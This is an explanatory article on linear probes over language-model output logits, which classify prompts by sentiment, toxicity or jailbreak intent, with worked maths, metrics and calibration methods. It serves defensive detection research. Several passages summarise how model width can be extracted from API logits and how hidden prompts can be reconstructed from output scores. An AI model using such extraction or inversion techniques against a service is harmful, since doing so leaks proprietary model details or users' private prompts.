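# Classifying Language Model Inputs with Linear Probes over the Output Vocabulary

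## Output scores, hidden activations and linear classifiers

A vocabulary-space probe is a linear classifier that labels a language model's input using the scores the model gives to possible next words. Depending on the task, a probe may sort film reviews into positive and negative, or separate ordinary requests from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a safety-trained model to do what it would otherwise refuse. The probe leaves the language model unchanged and only takes a weighted sum of some of the numbers the model computes while producing its reply.

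### From a prompt to token scores

Suppose a user types "How do I get into a locked car?" to a chat model. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports an average of 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English text. At that rate, the 31-character question is about eight tokens long.

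For each token the model looks up a vector, a list of d numbers. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, d is 4,096. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. Each layer adds to the vectors twice, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying the insides of language models. An attention block adds material gathered from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block then adds something computed from each position alone:

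x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The equations omit some rescaling steps. A hidden activation, written h, is the vector at one layer and one token position. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the activation at the last position can depend on the whole prompt. The model also predicts the first token of its reply at this position.

For the prediction the model needs one more object, the unembedding matrix W_U, which has a row of d numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the final hidden activation gives each token a raw score, its logit:

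logits = W_U h

Each logit is the dot product of one token's row with h, and it is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p = softmax(logits), or for a single token, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and the logits for the question about the car are 9 for "If", 7 for "Sorry" and 6 for "Sure" (invented numbers). The probabilities are then 84%, 11% and 4%. Adding 10 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to compress the unembedding matrix. The logits therefore carry one piece of information that the probabilities lack, their common level, which a probe on raw logits can use.

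The model then either takes the token with the largest logit or draws one at random according to the probabilities. *FlashHead* (2026), a paper on speeding up this last step, describes both procedures. The model appends the chosen token to the text and starts again. In the example, the reply most likely begins with "If", and the score of 7 for "Sorry" has no further effect. But that score may be far higher than the one "Sorry" would get after a question about boiling an egg. Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) built the detector in *Toxicity Detection for Free* on the observation that toxic prompts make a refusal more probable, even when it remains less probable than compliance. A vocabulary-space probe uses such scores, most of which the model discards after choosing a token.

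Language models produce a great many output scores. The vocabulary sizes below and the widths of the last three models come from Kadav and colleagues, who took them from the models' published configurations. The Llama widths come from *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) and the Llama 3 paper.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Width d | Logits per coordinate of h |
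|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 4,096 | 8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 4,096 | 31 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 201,088 | 2,880 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 248,320 | 2,560 | 97 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 262,144 | 2,560 | 102 |

Most experiments on vocabulary-space probes date from when models had 32,000-token vocabularies. A probe on a newer small model may have eight times as many features, computed from a hidden activation with fewer dimensions.

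### Two places to attach a linear probe

A linear probe takes a vector of features x from a model, multiplies each feature by a weight, and adds up the results together with a constant b, the bias:

s = w · x + b

If s exceeds a threshold, the probe assigns the label "positive", which in safety work usually means toxic or harmful. The usual way to find the weights is logistic regression, which converts s into a probability of the positive label using the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). Training adjusts w and b so that the labelled examples get high probabilities for their correct labels, and leaves the language model unchanged.

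The features can come from the hidden activation. In a standard example, *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), x is the activation at the last token of a sentence, generally a punctuation mark. Training minimizes the average of −log p(correct label) plus α‖w‖², where the second term penalizes large weights to discourage the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training set. The safety and sentiment classifiers in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) are more elaborate. They combine the activations of all tokens within each layer, then combine the layers, then apply a linear step.

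The features can also be the logits. With the same three-token vocabulary, a classifier might give "Sorry" a weight of +0.5, "Sure" −0.4 and "If" 0, with a bias of −1. The question about the locked car then scores 3.5 − 2.4 − 1 = 0.1, which the sigmoid converts to 52%. That seems about right for a request that could come from either a stranded driver or a thief. If the logits for a question about boiling an egg are 1 for "Sorry" and 8 for "Sure", it scores 0.5 − 3.2 − 1 = −3.7, which converts to 2%.

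The second arrangement is easier to interpret because each weight corresponds to a word. Someone reading the weights can see, for example, +0.5 next to "Sorry" and form a view of what the classifier responds to, or notice a weight on an absurd word. The coordinates of a hidden activation have no such names, and examining what makes one of them large is of limited help. Zhang and colleagues explain that networks represent more features than they have neurons by encoding the features as nearly perpendicular directions in the space of activations, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. As with all probes, the classifier shows that a label can be recovered from certain numbers, but not that the model uses those numbers to reach its own answer.

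Logits are also easier to access. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of probe on models that take images as well as text, and note in *The First to Know* that reading hidden activations requires more knowledge of a model's architecture than reading its outputs. However, a company that serves a model over the internet may expose only part of its outputs. Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* that their logit-based detector remained effective on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without complete access to the logits.

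Knowing which token each weight belongs to is of limited use when there are 128,256 weights. In a dense probe, nearly all the weights are non-zero, so its output is the sum of thousands of small contributions, which no short list of tokens can explain. A sparse probe has few enough non-zero weights for a reader to check them one by one, because most are exactly zero. A k-sparse probe has at most k non-zero weights; with k = 1, it is a threshold on the logit of a single token. Researchers can choose the tokens by hand or select them during training with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (the L1 penalty, or lasso).

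Sparsity can also help prevent overfitting. Hu and colleagues trained on 5,082 prompts with a Llama 2 model, whose 32,000 logits (36,000 in the paper, apparently an error) give a probe more than six weights per example. With that many weights, a classifier can fit its training set using tokens unrelated to the label. Penalising the weights is one way to reduce this risk.

### Measuring a detector

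Accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly, is a poor guide when one label is rare. Imagine 1,000 prompts, of which 70 are toxic. A detector that never flags anything is right 93% of the time. Three detectors with an accuracy of 95%, each making 50 mistakes, can look like this:

| | Toxic prompts caught (of 70) | Benign prompts flagged (of 930) | Share of flags that are correct |
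|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| Detector B | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Detector C | 70 | 50 | 58% |

Detector A misses most toxic prompts and detector C misses none, but accuracy does not reflect this difference. The columns show measures that do. The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of toxic prompts that a detector catches, which is 29%, 57% and 100% for detectors A, B and C. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign prompts that it flags, which is 0%, 2.2% and 5.4%. The last column shows precision.

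The 7% in the example is close to the real figure in ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users that is often used as a benchmark. Its test set has 362 toxic and 4,721 benign prompts, so a detector that flags nothing is 92.9% accurate. Hu and colleagues tested two established detectors on it, each at the threshold that maximised its accuracy. LlamaGuard, a language model fine-tuned to spot unsafe content, reached 95.5%, and OpenAI's Moderation API reached 94.9%. When the threshold was raised until only 0.1% of benign prompts were flagged, LlamaGuard caught 5.25% of the toxic prompts (19 of 362) and the Moderation API caught 6.08% (22 of 362). (The paper describes its accuracy metric as one for balanced data, but accuracies this high are consistent with these catch rates only on the unbalanced test set.) Accuracy can also understate how well a detector works. One variant of the paper's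 own probe, which took raw probabilities as features, had a best accuracy of 92.88%, the same as flagging nothing, yet it caught 87% of toxic prompts at a false positive rate of 10%.

Moving the threshold trades missed cases against false alarms, so researchers often want a single number that covers all thresholds. The AUROC, the area under a curve of TPR against FPR, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. If two toxic prompts score 5 and 2 and three benign ones score 4, 1 and 0, the toxic prompt scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83.

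The AUROC does not depend on how rare the positives are, which is convenient but also the main complaint against it. A detector that catches 80% of toxic prompts with a false positive rate of 1% would raise about 290 correct alarms and 47 false ones on the ToxicChat test set, a precision of 86%. If only one prompt in a thousand were toxic, the same detector would raise about twelve false alarms for every correct one, but its ROC curve would be the same. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argued on such grounds, in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, that ROC curves lead people to overestimate a classifier's reliability when the data are unbalanced. The alternative is to plot precision against recall and take the area under that curve, the AUPRC. Random guessing gives an AUPRC about equal to the share of positives, which is 0.07 on ToxicChat.

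*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the AUPRC is not generally superior when classes are unbalanced, although many papers now treat it as the better metric for rare positives. The AUPRC can also favour improvements for subgroups in which positive labels are more common. For a filter meant for deployment, developers can avoid this dispute by fixing the false positive rate that users will tolerate and reporting the TPR at that rate. A service that receives a million benign prompts a day would wrongly block 50,000 of them at an FPR of 5%, and 1,000 at 0.1%. Hu and colleagues suspect that TPR at a low FPR is the most relevant of their metrics in practice.

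The true positive rate at a low false positive rate (FPR) is also the noisiest metric, because the threshold depends on the few benign prompts with the highest scores. With 4,721 benign prompts, an FPR of 0.1% allows four false alarms, and 0.01%, which the paper also reports, allows none. The detector's highest-scoring benign prompt, at 7.92, was a request for "naughty lines" to use on a partner. At an FPR of 0.01%, only toxic prompts that score above 7.92 count as detected, but an annotator could reasonably have labeled that request toxic.

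### Names and scope

The method has no settled name. Zhao and colleagues call it linear probing on logit distributions. Hu and colleagues describe it as sparse logistic regression on the logits of the first response token, and call their detector MULI (Moderation Using LLM Introspection). Papers on jailbreaks tend to use terms like detection from logits, as Candogan and colleagues do, or "token-level logits", as in *SelfGrader* (2026). *SelfGrader* prompts a model to grade the input, and its detector uses the scores of a small fixed set of tokens. The designs differ in how many tokens they use and whether they train any weights, and the names do not reliably indicate either.

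Probes on output scores and probes on hidden activations both classify the input. Judging a finished response is a separate problem. A detector for it may need to see the whole reply, and by then a service that displays text as the model writes it has already shown the user the harmful part. Working from the prompt alone avoids the delay. Researchers at Anthropic, writing about linear probes on hidden activations, give two further reasons to classify the prompt: a prompt classifier processes the same text as the model it guards and can share its computation, and input tokens make up the vast majority of the tokens that such a system processes. Some systems classify both the prompt and the response. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), which studies models that produce text by diffusion instead of one token after another, combines a prompt classifier and a response classifier, with accuracies of 96.6%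 and 96.1% respectively on the model LLaDA-8B. A probe on the scores for the first token of a reply is an input classifier, because the model has processed the prompt but has not yet written anything.

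## How weights on words relate to a direction in activation space

At the last token of the prompt, the model computes all its logits from one hidden activation, h. A weighted sum of the logits is therefore also a weighted sum of the coordinates of h. For any weights w on the raw logits,

w · (W_U h) = (W_Uᵀ w) · h

where W_Uᵀ is the unembedding matrix with its rows turned into columns. The left side is the score of a vocabulary-space probe before it adds the bias. The right side is the score of a linear probe on h with the weights u = W_Uᵀ w.

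### Proof and consequences

Write r_i for the row of W_U that belongs to token i. The logit of token i is r_i · h, so the probe's score is

Σ_i w_i (r_i · h) = (Σ_i w_i r_i) · h

The bracketed sum on the right is u. It adds the tokens' rows, each multiplied by its weight, and has d coordinates regardless of the number of tokens. If the two probes have the same bias, they give every input the same score.

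He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, use the two-token case to test subject–verb agreement. For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", they subtract the logit of "is" from the logit of "are", which gives h · (r_are − r_is). The same algebra works for any features linear in h, including token scores that a linear map produces from an earlier layer. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) uses it to interpret probes trained on 64 principal components of a model's activations, converting each probe's 64 weights into one vector in the original space. That vector always lies in the 64-dimensional subspace spanned by the components. Multiplying by W_U normally imposes no such limit, because it maps d numbers to a much longer list.

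The identity holds for the activation that W_U multiplies, which comes after a final rescaling step. This step divides the vector by its size, which varies between inputs, so a probe attached just before the rescaling is only approximately equivalent.

Weights on the vocabulary therefore add no information to h. If a vocabulary-space probe and a dense probe differ in accuracy, the cause must be the penalty or another fitting detail, a transform of the logits, or a difference in layer or token position. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token, so h in principle identifies the whole prompt and therefore any label that depends only on the prompt. The practical limit is how much of this information a linear formula can extract.

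He and colleagues show how much the choice of direction matters. Early in the training of Pythia-1B, a small open model, they found an activation for the cabinet prompt that gave "is" a higher logit than "are". When they multiplied the same activation by the unembedding matrix from the end of training, "are" had the higher logit. Linear probes on such early activations could already distinguish singular from plural subjects. The two-word score failed because r_are − r_is was a poor direction at that stage, whereas the linear probes learned their own directions.

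A penalty also affects which direction training chooses. Suppose two probes carry the same squared penalty, one on the coordinates of u and the other on the token weights w. The first pays ‖u‖² for a direction. The second pays for the cheapest set of token weights that produces it, which costs

uᵀ (W_Uᵀ W_U)⁻¹ u

if W_U has rank d. A direction along which the token rows vary widely is cheap for the second probe, and one along which they hardly vary is expensive. Two probes that can express exactly the same classifiers may therefore settle on different ones. An L1 penalty likewise favours directions that a small total weight on tokens can produce.

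### Two word lists for one classifier

In a model with d = 2 and the token rows "good" = (1, 0) and "bad" = (−1, 0), all the weights below produce the same direction.

| Weight on "good" | Weight on "bad" | Direction u | L1 norm of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| 0 | −2 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | (2, 0) | 4 |

The four probes in the table give the same score for every activation. For h = (1.5, 4), for example, the logits are 1.5 and −1.5, and each probe gives a score of 3. Someone who saw only the weights would probably describe the first probe as a contrast between praise and criticism, and the second as a detector of praise. The last probe has a positive weight on "bad", which makes the word look like evidence for a positive review.

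An L1 penalty rules out the last set of weights, whose L1 norm is twice that of the others, but it does not distinguish among the first three. Any weights of the form (1 + t, −1 + t) with t between −1 and 1 also have an L1 norm of 2. In a real model the rows for "good" and "bad" are not exact opposites, so exact ties should be rare. Near-ties are more plausible, and small quirks of the training set could then determine which words end up on the list.

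### How many tokens a direction needs

If a model's vocabulary is larger than d, many different sets of token weights give the same classifier. W_Uᵀ maps V token weights to d coordinates, so at least V − d linearly independent weight vectors map to zero. Adding any of them to w leaves every score unchanged. In Llama 3 8B, the weights can vary along at least 128,256 − 4,096 = 124,160 dimensions without affecting the classifier.

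In the other direction, d tokens are always enough if W_U has full column rank, meaning rank d. Some d of its rows are then linearly independent, and a set of d independent vectors in d dimensions is a basis. To copy a dense probe with direction u, one picks such a set of tokens and solves d equations for d weights. (The two-word model lacks full column rank. Both its rows lie on the first axis, so no weights can reproduce a probe on the second coordinate.)

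The tokens in the basis don't have to be related to the task. In Llama 3 8B, 4,096 suitable fragments of Thai words or computer code could reproduce any linear sentiment probe. About 97% of the weights would be zero, so a reader might call the probe sparse, but it could express every classifier that a dense probe can.

Sparsity therefore restricts the probe meaningfully only when it may use far fewer than d tokens. With k tokens, u must lie in the span of their k rows. Llama 3 8B has about 8.2 billion possible token pairs, but each pair limits u to a plane in a 4,096-dimensional space.

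Whether a few tokens suffice depends on the concept. Some work on linear representations defines a concept's direction as the difference between the rows for paired words, such as "male" and "female", and a two-token probe suits such a concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) argues, however, that concepts such as truthfulness don't correspond to any specific pair of tokens. If truthfulness has a direction in the final activation, some set of weights on at most d tokens will produce it, but that set may not be small, and its words may be unrelated to truth.

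### Recovering activations from outputs

All this depends on the logits having low rank, meaning that the V logits vary in at most d independent ways. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) gives a short proof. W_U has d columns, so its rank is at most d and its outputs lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions. Anyone who has collected d linearly independent outputs to identify that subspace can then use d token scores from a new prompt to compute all the others.

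This makes it possible to measure a model's width from its outputs alone. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) sent models many random prompts, stacked the resulting logit vectors into a matrix, and computed its singular values, which measure how much the outputs vary along each independent direction. Rounding errors keep the singular values beyond the model's width slightly above zero, so they estimated the width by counting the values before the largest relative drop between neighbours.

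| Model | True width d | Width measured from logits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

Finlayson and colleagues used the same kind of drop to estimate the width of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo at 4,096. GPT-2 Small is the only model whose estimated width is clearly wrong. Carlini and colleagues traced the error to the model itself, which effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions, so full column rank is a slight idealisation for such a model.

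The idealisation may not be so slight in practice. Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, set more than 30% of the dimensions of the unembedding matrix to zero without significantly changing the model's predictions. A probe on h can read such a dimension as easily as any other, even though it hardly affects the logits. A vocabulary-space probe may need very large weights to recover it, which a penalty will discourage.

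*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) tests the low rank in practice by training a second language model to reconstruct hidden prompts from the output scores of a first. An earlier method gave the second model the log-probabilities of the entire vocabulary at the first reply token, or 32,000 numbers for Llama 2. Nazir and colleagues instead kept d + 100 randomly chosen tokens, about 4,200, and subtracted the log-probability of one reference token from each. They included the extra 100 in case some tokens' rows nearly duplicated one another. The shorter input recovered 24.3% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly, compared with 17.0% for the full vocabulary. For the base Llama 2 model, it recovered 27.0%, compared with 26.6%. As the theory predicts, discarding nearly 28,000 scores did not reduce recovery.

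The theory covers only the scores at one position. A probe that also used the scores for later tokens of the reply would draw on more activations, and W_U alone does not limit how many independent features those could supply. However, *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) reports that matrices of logits over many possible continuations are also close to low rank.

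### Log-probabilities and the softmax normaliser

Companies that serve models over the internet more often expose log-probabilities than raw logits. The log-probability of a token is its logit minus a quantity common to all tokens:

log p_i = z_i − log Z, where Z = Σ_j exp(z_j)

Z is the softmax normaliser, the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. A probe with weights w on the log-probabilities has the score

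Σ_i w_i log p_i = u · h − (Σ_i w_i) log Z

If the weights sum to zero, the normaliser term, log Z, cancels and the probe is still linear in h. Otherwise the score also depends on log Z, multiplied by the sum of the weights.

We can see the effect by adding a third token, "The" = (0, 1), to the two-word model and giving it a weight of zero. Film review A has the activation (1.5, 0) and review B has (1.5, 4). "Good" has the same logit after both reviews, and so does "bad", but "The" has a probability of 18% after review A and 92% after review B.

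| Features | Weights on "good" and "bad" | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logits | (1, −1) | 3 | 3 |
| Raw logits | (2, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Log-probabilities | (1, −1) | 3 | 3 |
| Log-probabilities | (2, 0) | −0.48 | −5.17 |

The weights (1, −1) and (2, 0), which define the same classifier on raw logits, now give different results. With (2, 0), review B's score drops by almost five points because the next word is likely to start a new sentence, which has nothing to do with whether the reviewer liked the film. Real models also tend to predict the start of a new sentence after a review. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) point out in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* that words like "The" are far more probable after a review than words that express an opinion.

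Saunshi and colleagues also found that a quadratic function of h fits log Z very well in GPT-2. A log-probability probe whose weights do not sum to zero is therefore roughly a quadratic classifier on h. It uses no information beyond h, but it can draw boundaries that no linear probe on h can, so it might do better or worse than one.

The size of the effect also depends on how developers trained the model. Some add a penalty called z-loss to stabilise training. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) explains that this penalty is smallest at Z = 1, where log Z is zero and the log-probabilities equal the raw logits. The closer training brings Z to 1 on the inputs being classified, the less it matters whether a probe uses log-probabilities or raw logits.

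The average of the raw logits, which can't be recovered from the probabilities, enters a probe in a similar way. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) isolates this average as r̄ · h, where r̄ is the mean of the rows of W_U. The score of a probe on raw logits includes this average multiplied by the sum of the probe's weights.

Someone who has only log-probabilities can still build a probe that is linear in h. Golowich and colleagues subtract the mean log-probability of the whole vocabulary from each token's log-probability, which cancels log Z and leaves (r_i − r̄) · h. Subtracting the log-probability of a single reference token, as Nazir and colleagues do, also works and needs far fewer log-probabilities. If W_U has full column rank, probes on either set of differences can produce every direction in activation space, unless some non-zero activation gives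 all tokens the same logit.

### Other transforms of the logits

Researchers often standardise features before training, by subtracting each feature's mean m_i over the training set and dividing by its standard deviation s_i. This preserves the identity. The direction becomes

u = Σ_i (w_i / s_i) r_i

and the means only change the bias. The penalty, however, now acts on different numbers. If the logit of a token varies little, s_i is small, so a modest weight on the standardised feature amounts to a large weight on the raw logit.

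The identity does not hold for log-odds, which Hu and colleagues use in MULI. The log-odds of a token are log p_i − log(1 − p_i), which equals the token's logit minus the logarithm of the sum of exp(z_j) over all the other tokens. This normaliser differs between tokens, so weights that sum to zero no longer cancel it. In the example with "The", the weights (1, −1) on log-odds give 4.50 for review A and 3.07 for review B. For a token with a probability of 1% or less, log(1 − p_i) is almost zero, so the log-odds nearly equal the log-probability. The departure from the identity therefore comes mainly from the few most likely tokens.

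Probabilities are further from being linear functions of h. Saunshi and colleagues reduced GPT-2's whole probability vector to 768 random mixtures, the same dimension as h, and trained linear classifiers on them. On film-review sentences, the mixtures gave 67.5% accuracy, compared with 87.5% for h itself. On news articles from four categories, they gave 58.5%, compared with 90.7% for h. By the identity, a linear map could have recovered h almost completely from 768 random mixtures of the raw logits, so the loss must come largely from the softmax.

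Some weightings of the probabilities come closer to a linear function of h, such as the average of the token rows, with each row weighted by its token's probability. If log Z were exactly quadratic in h, this average would be linear in h. In GPT-2, the best linear fit left between 18% and 39% of the average's squared length unexplained, depending on the dataset.

Taking the logarithm of a sum of probabilities can restore approximate linearity. In *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, Wang (2026) considers a model that has to decide whether a word in a sentence names a place. The evidence for "place" is a weighted sum of the probabilities of all tokens that usually name places, such as "Qatar". If the rows for these tokens are nearly the same vector r, the sum is roughly proportional to exp(r · h) / Z, and its logarithm is close to r · h − log Z plus a constant. Subtracting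 one class's logarithm from another's cancels log Z, so the difference is approximately linear in h. The approximation gets worse as the rows within a class spread out.

Some models also cap their logits, for example by replacing each logit z with c · tanh(z / c). With c = 30, a logit of 10 becomes 9.6 and a logit of 40 becomes 26.1. A weighted sum of several capped logits is not linear in h, but it is nearly linear when all of them are small compared with c. A probe on a single token classifies inputs the same way once its threshold is adjusted, because the cap keeps the inputs in the same order. Anyone who knows c can undo the cap before applying the weights.

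## Classifying with a few chosen words

The simplest vocabulary-space probe needs no training. To separate two classes, someone picks one word for each, called a label word, then gives one label word a weight of +1, the other −1, and all other words zero.

To classify a film review this way, one adds "It was" after the review and gives the whole text to a language model. The probe then subtracts the logit of "terrible" from that of "great":

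s = z_great − z_terrible

If s is above zero, the probe labels the review positive. Because the weights sum to zero, log-probabilities would give the same score. The words "It was" make the next word likely to be an adjective rather than the start of a new sentence.

In *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, Schick and Schütze (2020) call the added text a pattern and the mapping from classes to words a verbalizer. Their method, pattern-exploiting training (PET), also handles more than two classes. For restaurant reviews, they matched ratings of one to five stars to the words "terrible", "bad", "okay", "good" and "great", and predicted the rating whose word had the highest score.

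Most of the early experiments used masked language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in a blank and can read the words on both sides of it. The classifier then uses the activation at the blank instead of the one at the last token. *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (Gao, Fisch and Chen, 2020) tested "great" and "terrible" as the words for the positive and negative labels in SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences. Without any labelled examples, RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters, reached 83.6% accuracy, compared with 50.9% for always guessing the more common label.

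### Correcting for a favoured word

A model may score "great" above "terrible" regardless of the review, for instance because "great" is more common. One way to measure this preference is to replace the review with "N/A". The logits below are invented.

| Text before "It was" | "great" | "terrible" | Difference | Difference minus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A joy from start to finish." | 9.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
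| "No reason to watch it." | 6.0 | 5.2 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| "N/A" | 7.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Without a correction, the probe labels both reviews positive. But the margin in favour of "great" is smaller for the second review than for "N/A", so the review counts as evidence against the film. Subtracting 1.5 from every score gives both reviews the right label.

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) introduced this correction as contextual calibration in *Calibrate Before Use*. They used probabilities, dividing each label word's probability by its probability for the empty input. For the second review, "great" has 69% of the probability that the two words share, and "terrible" has 31%. For the empty input "N/A", the shares are 82% and 18%. Dividing gives 0.84 for "great" and 1.70 for "terrible", which rescale to 33% and 67%. The sigmoid of −0.7 is also 33%.

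A language model can be strongly biased towards one label even when the input gives no reason to prefer it. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt with one positive and one negative example, it assigned the input "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being "Positive". They traced such biases to the model's tendency to predict labels that are frequent in the prompt's examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training data. When GPT-3 sorted texts into 14 equally frequent topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The SST-2 accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter version ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending on the order of the same four examples.

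Calibration raised that version's accuracy on SST-2 from 57.2% to 71.4% with no examples in the prompt, and from 59.1% to 79.9% with four. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 gained less, from 71.6% to 75.8% with no examples and from 93.6% to 94.3% with four. The gain also depends on the choice of empty input. In a test with one example in the prompt, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 74.2% with "N/A", to 69.1% with "the", and to 79.3% with a string of random letters.

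Later methods mostly change how they estimate the preference. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) writes the standard calibrations for two label words as a single rule that predicts positive if the difference between the words' scores exceeds a reference point c. Contextual calibration takes c from an empty input, domain-context calibration from random words typical of the task, and batch calibration from the average over a batch of test inputs. All three set the bias of a linear probe. If c is the same for every input, calibration doesn't change how the inputs are ranked, so it can improve accuracy but not AUROC.

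Each estimate can go wrong. *Batch Calibration* (2023) points out that "N/A" is not neutral in tasks that compare two texts. When both texts are "N/A", they match, so the model favours "entailment", the label for a second text that follows from the first. Averaging over a batch avoids this problem but works badly when one class is rare. Suppose a batch has 93 benign prompts, whose differences average −4 with a standard deviation of 1, and seven toxic prompts, whose differences average +2. The batch average is −3.58, and using it as the threshold would flag about a third of the benign prompts.

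The preference also depends on the rest of the prompt, so *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) runs the "N/A" test separately for each order of the labels in the prompt. Estimating the preference separately for every input would be more precise, but *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) warns that this can require too much computation.

No choice of c helps if the model scores "great" higher for bad reviews than for good ones. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) argues that correcting the preference alone is not enough when a model makes persistent mistakes, and that such mistakes are a particular danger with many classes.

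### Searching for label words

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 2.5 billion ordered pairs of label words, too many to test one by one. PET included a search that starts from random words and repeatedly replaces each with the token that best separates its class from the others. *Automatically Identifying Words That Can Serve as Labels for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Schick, Schmid and Schütze, 2020) introduced PETAL, which replaces this search with a direct calculation for each token.

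Their first criterion treated each token's probability as a prediction of the class and measured how well it fitted the labels. For nearly every class it chose words like "the", "Your" and "reader". An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose "the" has a probability of 10% on every question, while "health" has 1% on health questions and 0.01% on others. With equal weight on the two groups, the cost is −log p on health questions plus −log(1 − p) on the rest:

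"the": 2.30 + 0.11 = 2.41

"health": 4.61 + 0.00 = 4.61

"The" scores higher because almost any token has a low probability on the other questions, so the second term hardly matters. PETAL's second criterion compares the token's average log-odds in the two groups. The difference is zero for "the" and 4.6 for "health". On real questions, this criterion gave words such as "Patients", "health" and "Health" for the health category.

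PETAL then averages the logits of ten words per class, which amounts to a probe with a weight of one tenth on each word. Schick and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the words on four tasks, fine-tuning the language model on 50 labelled examples for each. Average accuracy was 57.2% with random words, 62.8% with PET's original search, 66.4% with PETAL and 69.1% with words chosen by hand.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi et al., 2020) uses a dense probe to choose its words. It first trains a logistic classifier on the activation at the blank. It then applies the classifier to each token's row of the unembedding matrix, in place of an activation, and keeps the tokens that score highest for each class. The rows of these tokens point most nearly along the classifier's direction, but combining them with equal weights may not reproduce that direction. For RoBERTa, the words included "marvelous"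 and "philanthrop" for positive reviews, and "worse" and "incompetence" for negative ones. Finally, it searches for extra prompt tokens that make the label words more accurate. The best prompt for RoBERTa put "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank.

Gao and colleagues search more exhaustively in their method, LM-BFF. For each class, they list the words that the model finds most likely on the training examples, try combinations of them, fine-tune the model with the best ones, and choose the combination that performs best on held-out examples. The search found plausible pairs such as "irresistible" and "pathetic", but also the less plausible "delicious" and "bad".

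Fine-tuning can hide a poor choice of words. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 16 examples per class and measured 92.7% accuracy on SST-2 with "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative. Accuracy was 91.5% with "cat" for positive and "dog" for negative, and 83.2% even with "great" and "terrible" swapped. The model readily learns new meanings for the words during fine-tuning, so we can infer little from these results about a probe that leaves the model unchanged.

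Wang, Xu and McAuley (2022), in *Automatic Multi-Label Prompting*, compared word lists on an unchanged RoBERTa-large. Their own method, AMuLaP, averages each token's probability over the examples of each class and assigns the token to the class with the highest average. It then keeps the most probable tokens in each class and sums their probabilities. The assignment step prevents a word like "good", which was among the ten most likely words for both positive and negative reviews, from counting toward both classes. In the table, the rows with 64 examples come from this paper's experiments, and the second and last rows come from Shin and colleagues.

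| How the words were chosen | Labelled examples | SST-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| By hand: "great", "terrible" | 0 | 83.6% |
| By hand: "fantastic", "terrible" | 0 | 85.2% |
| PETAL, first criterion | 64 | 75.6% |
| PETAL, second criterion | 64 | 85.3% |
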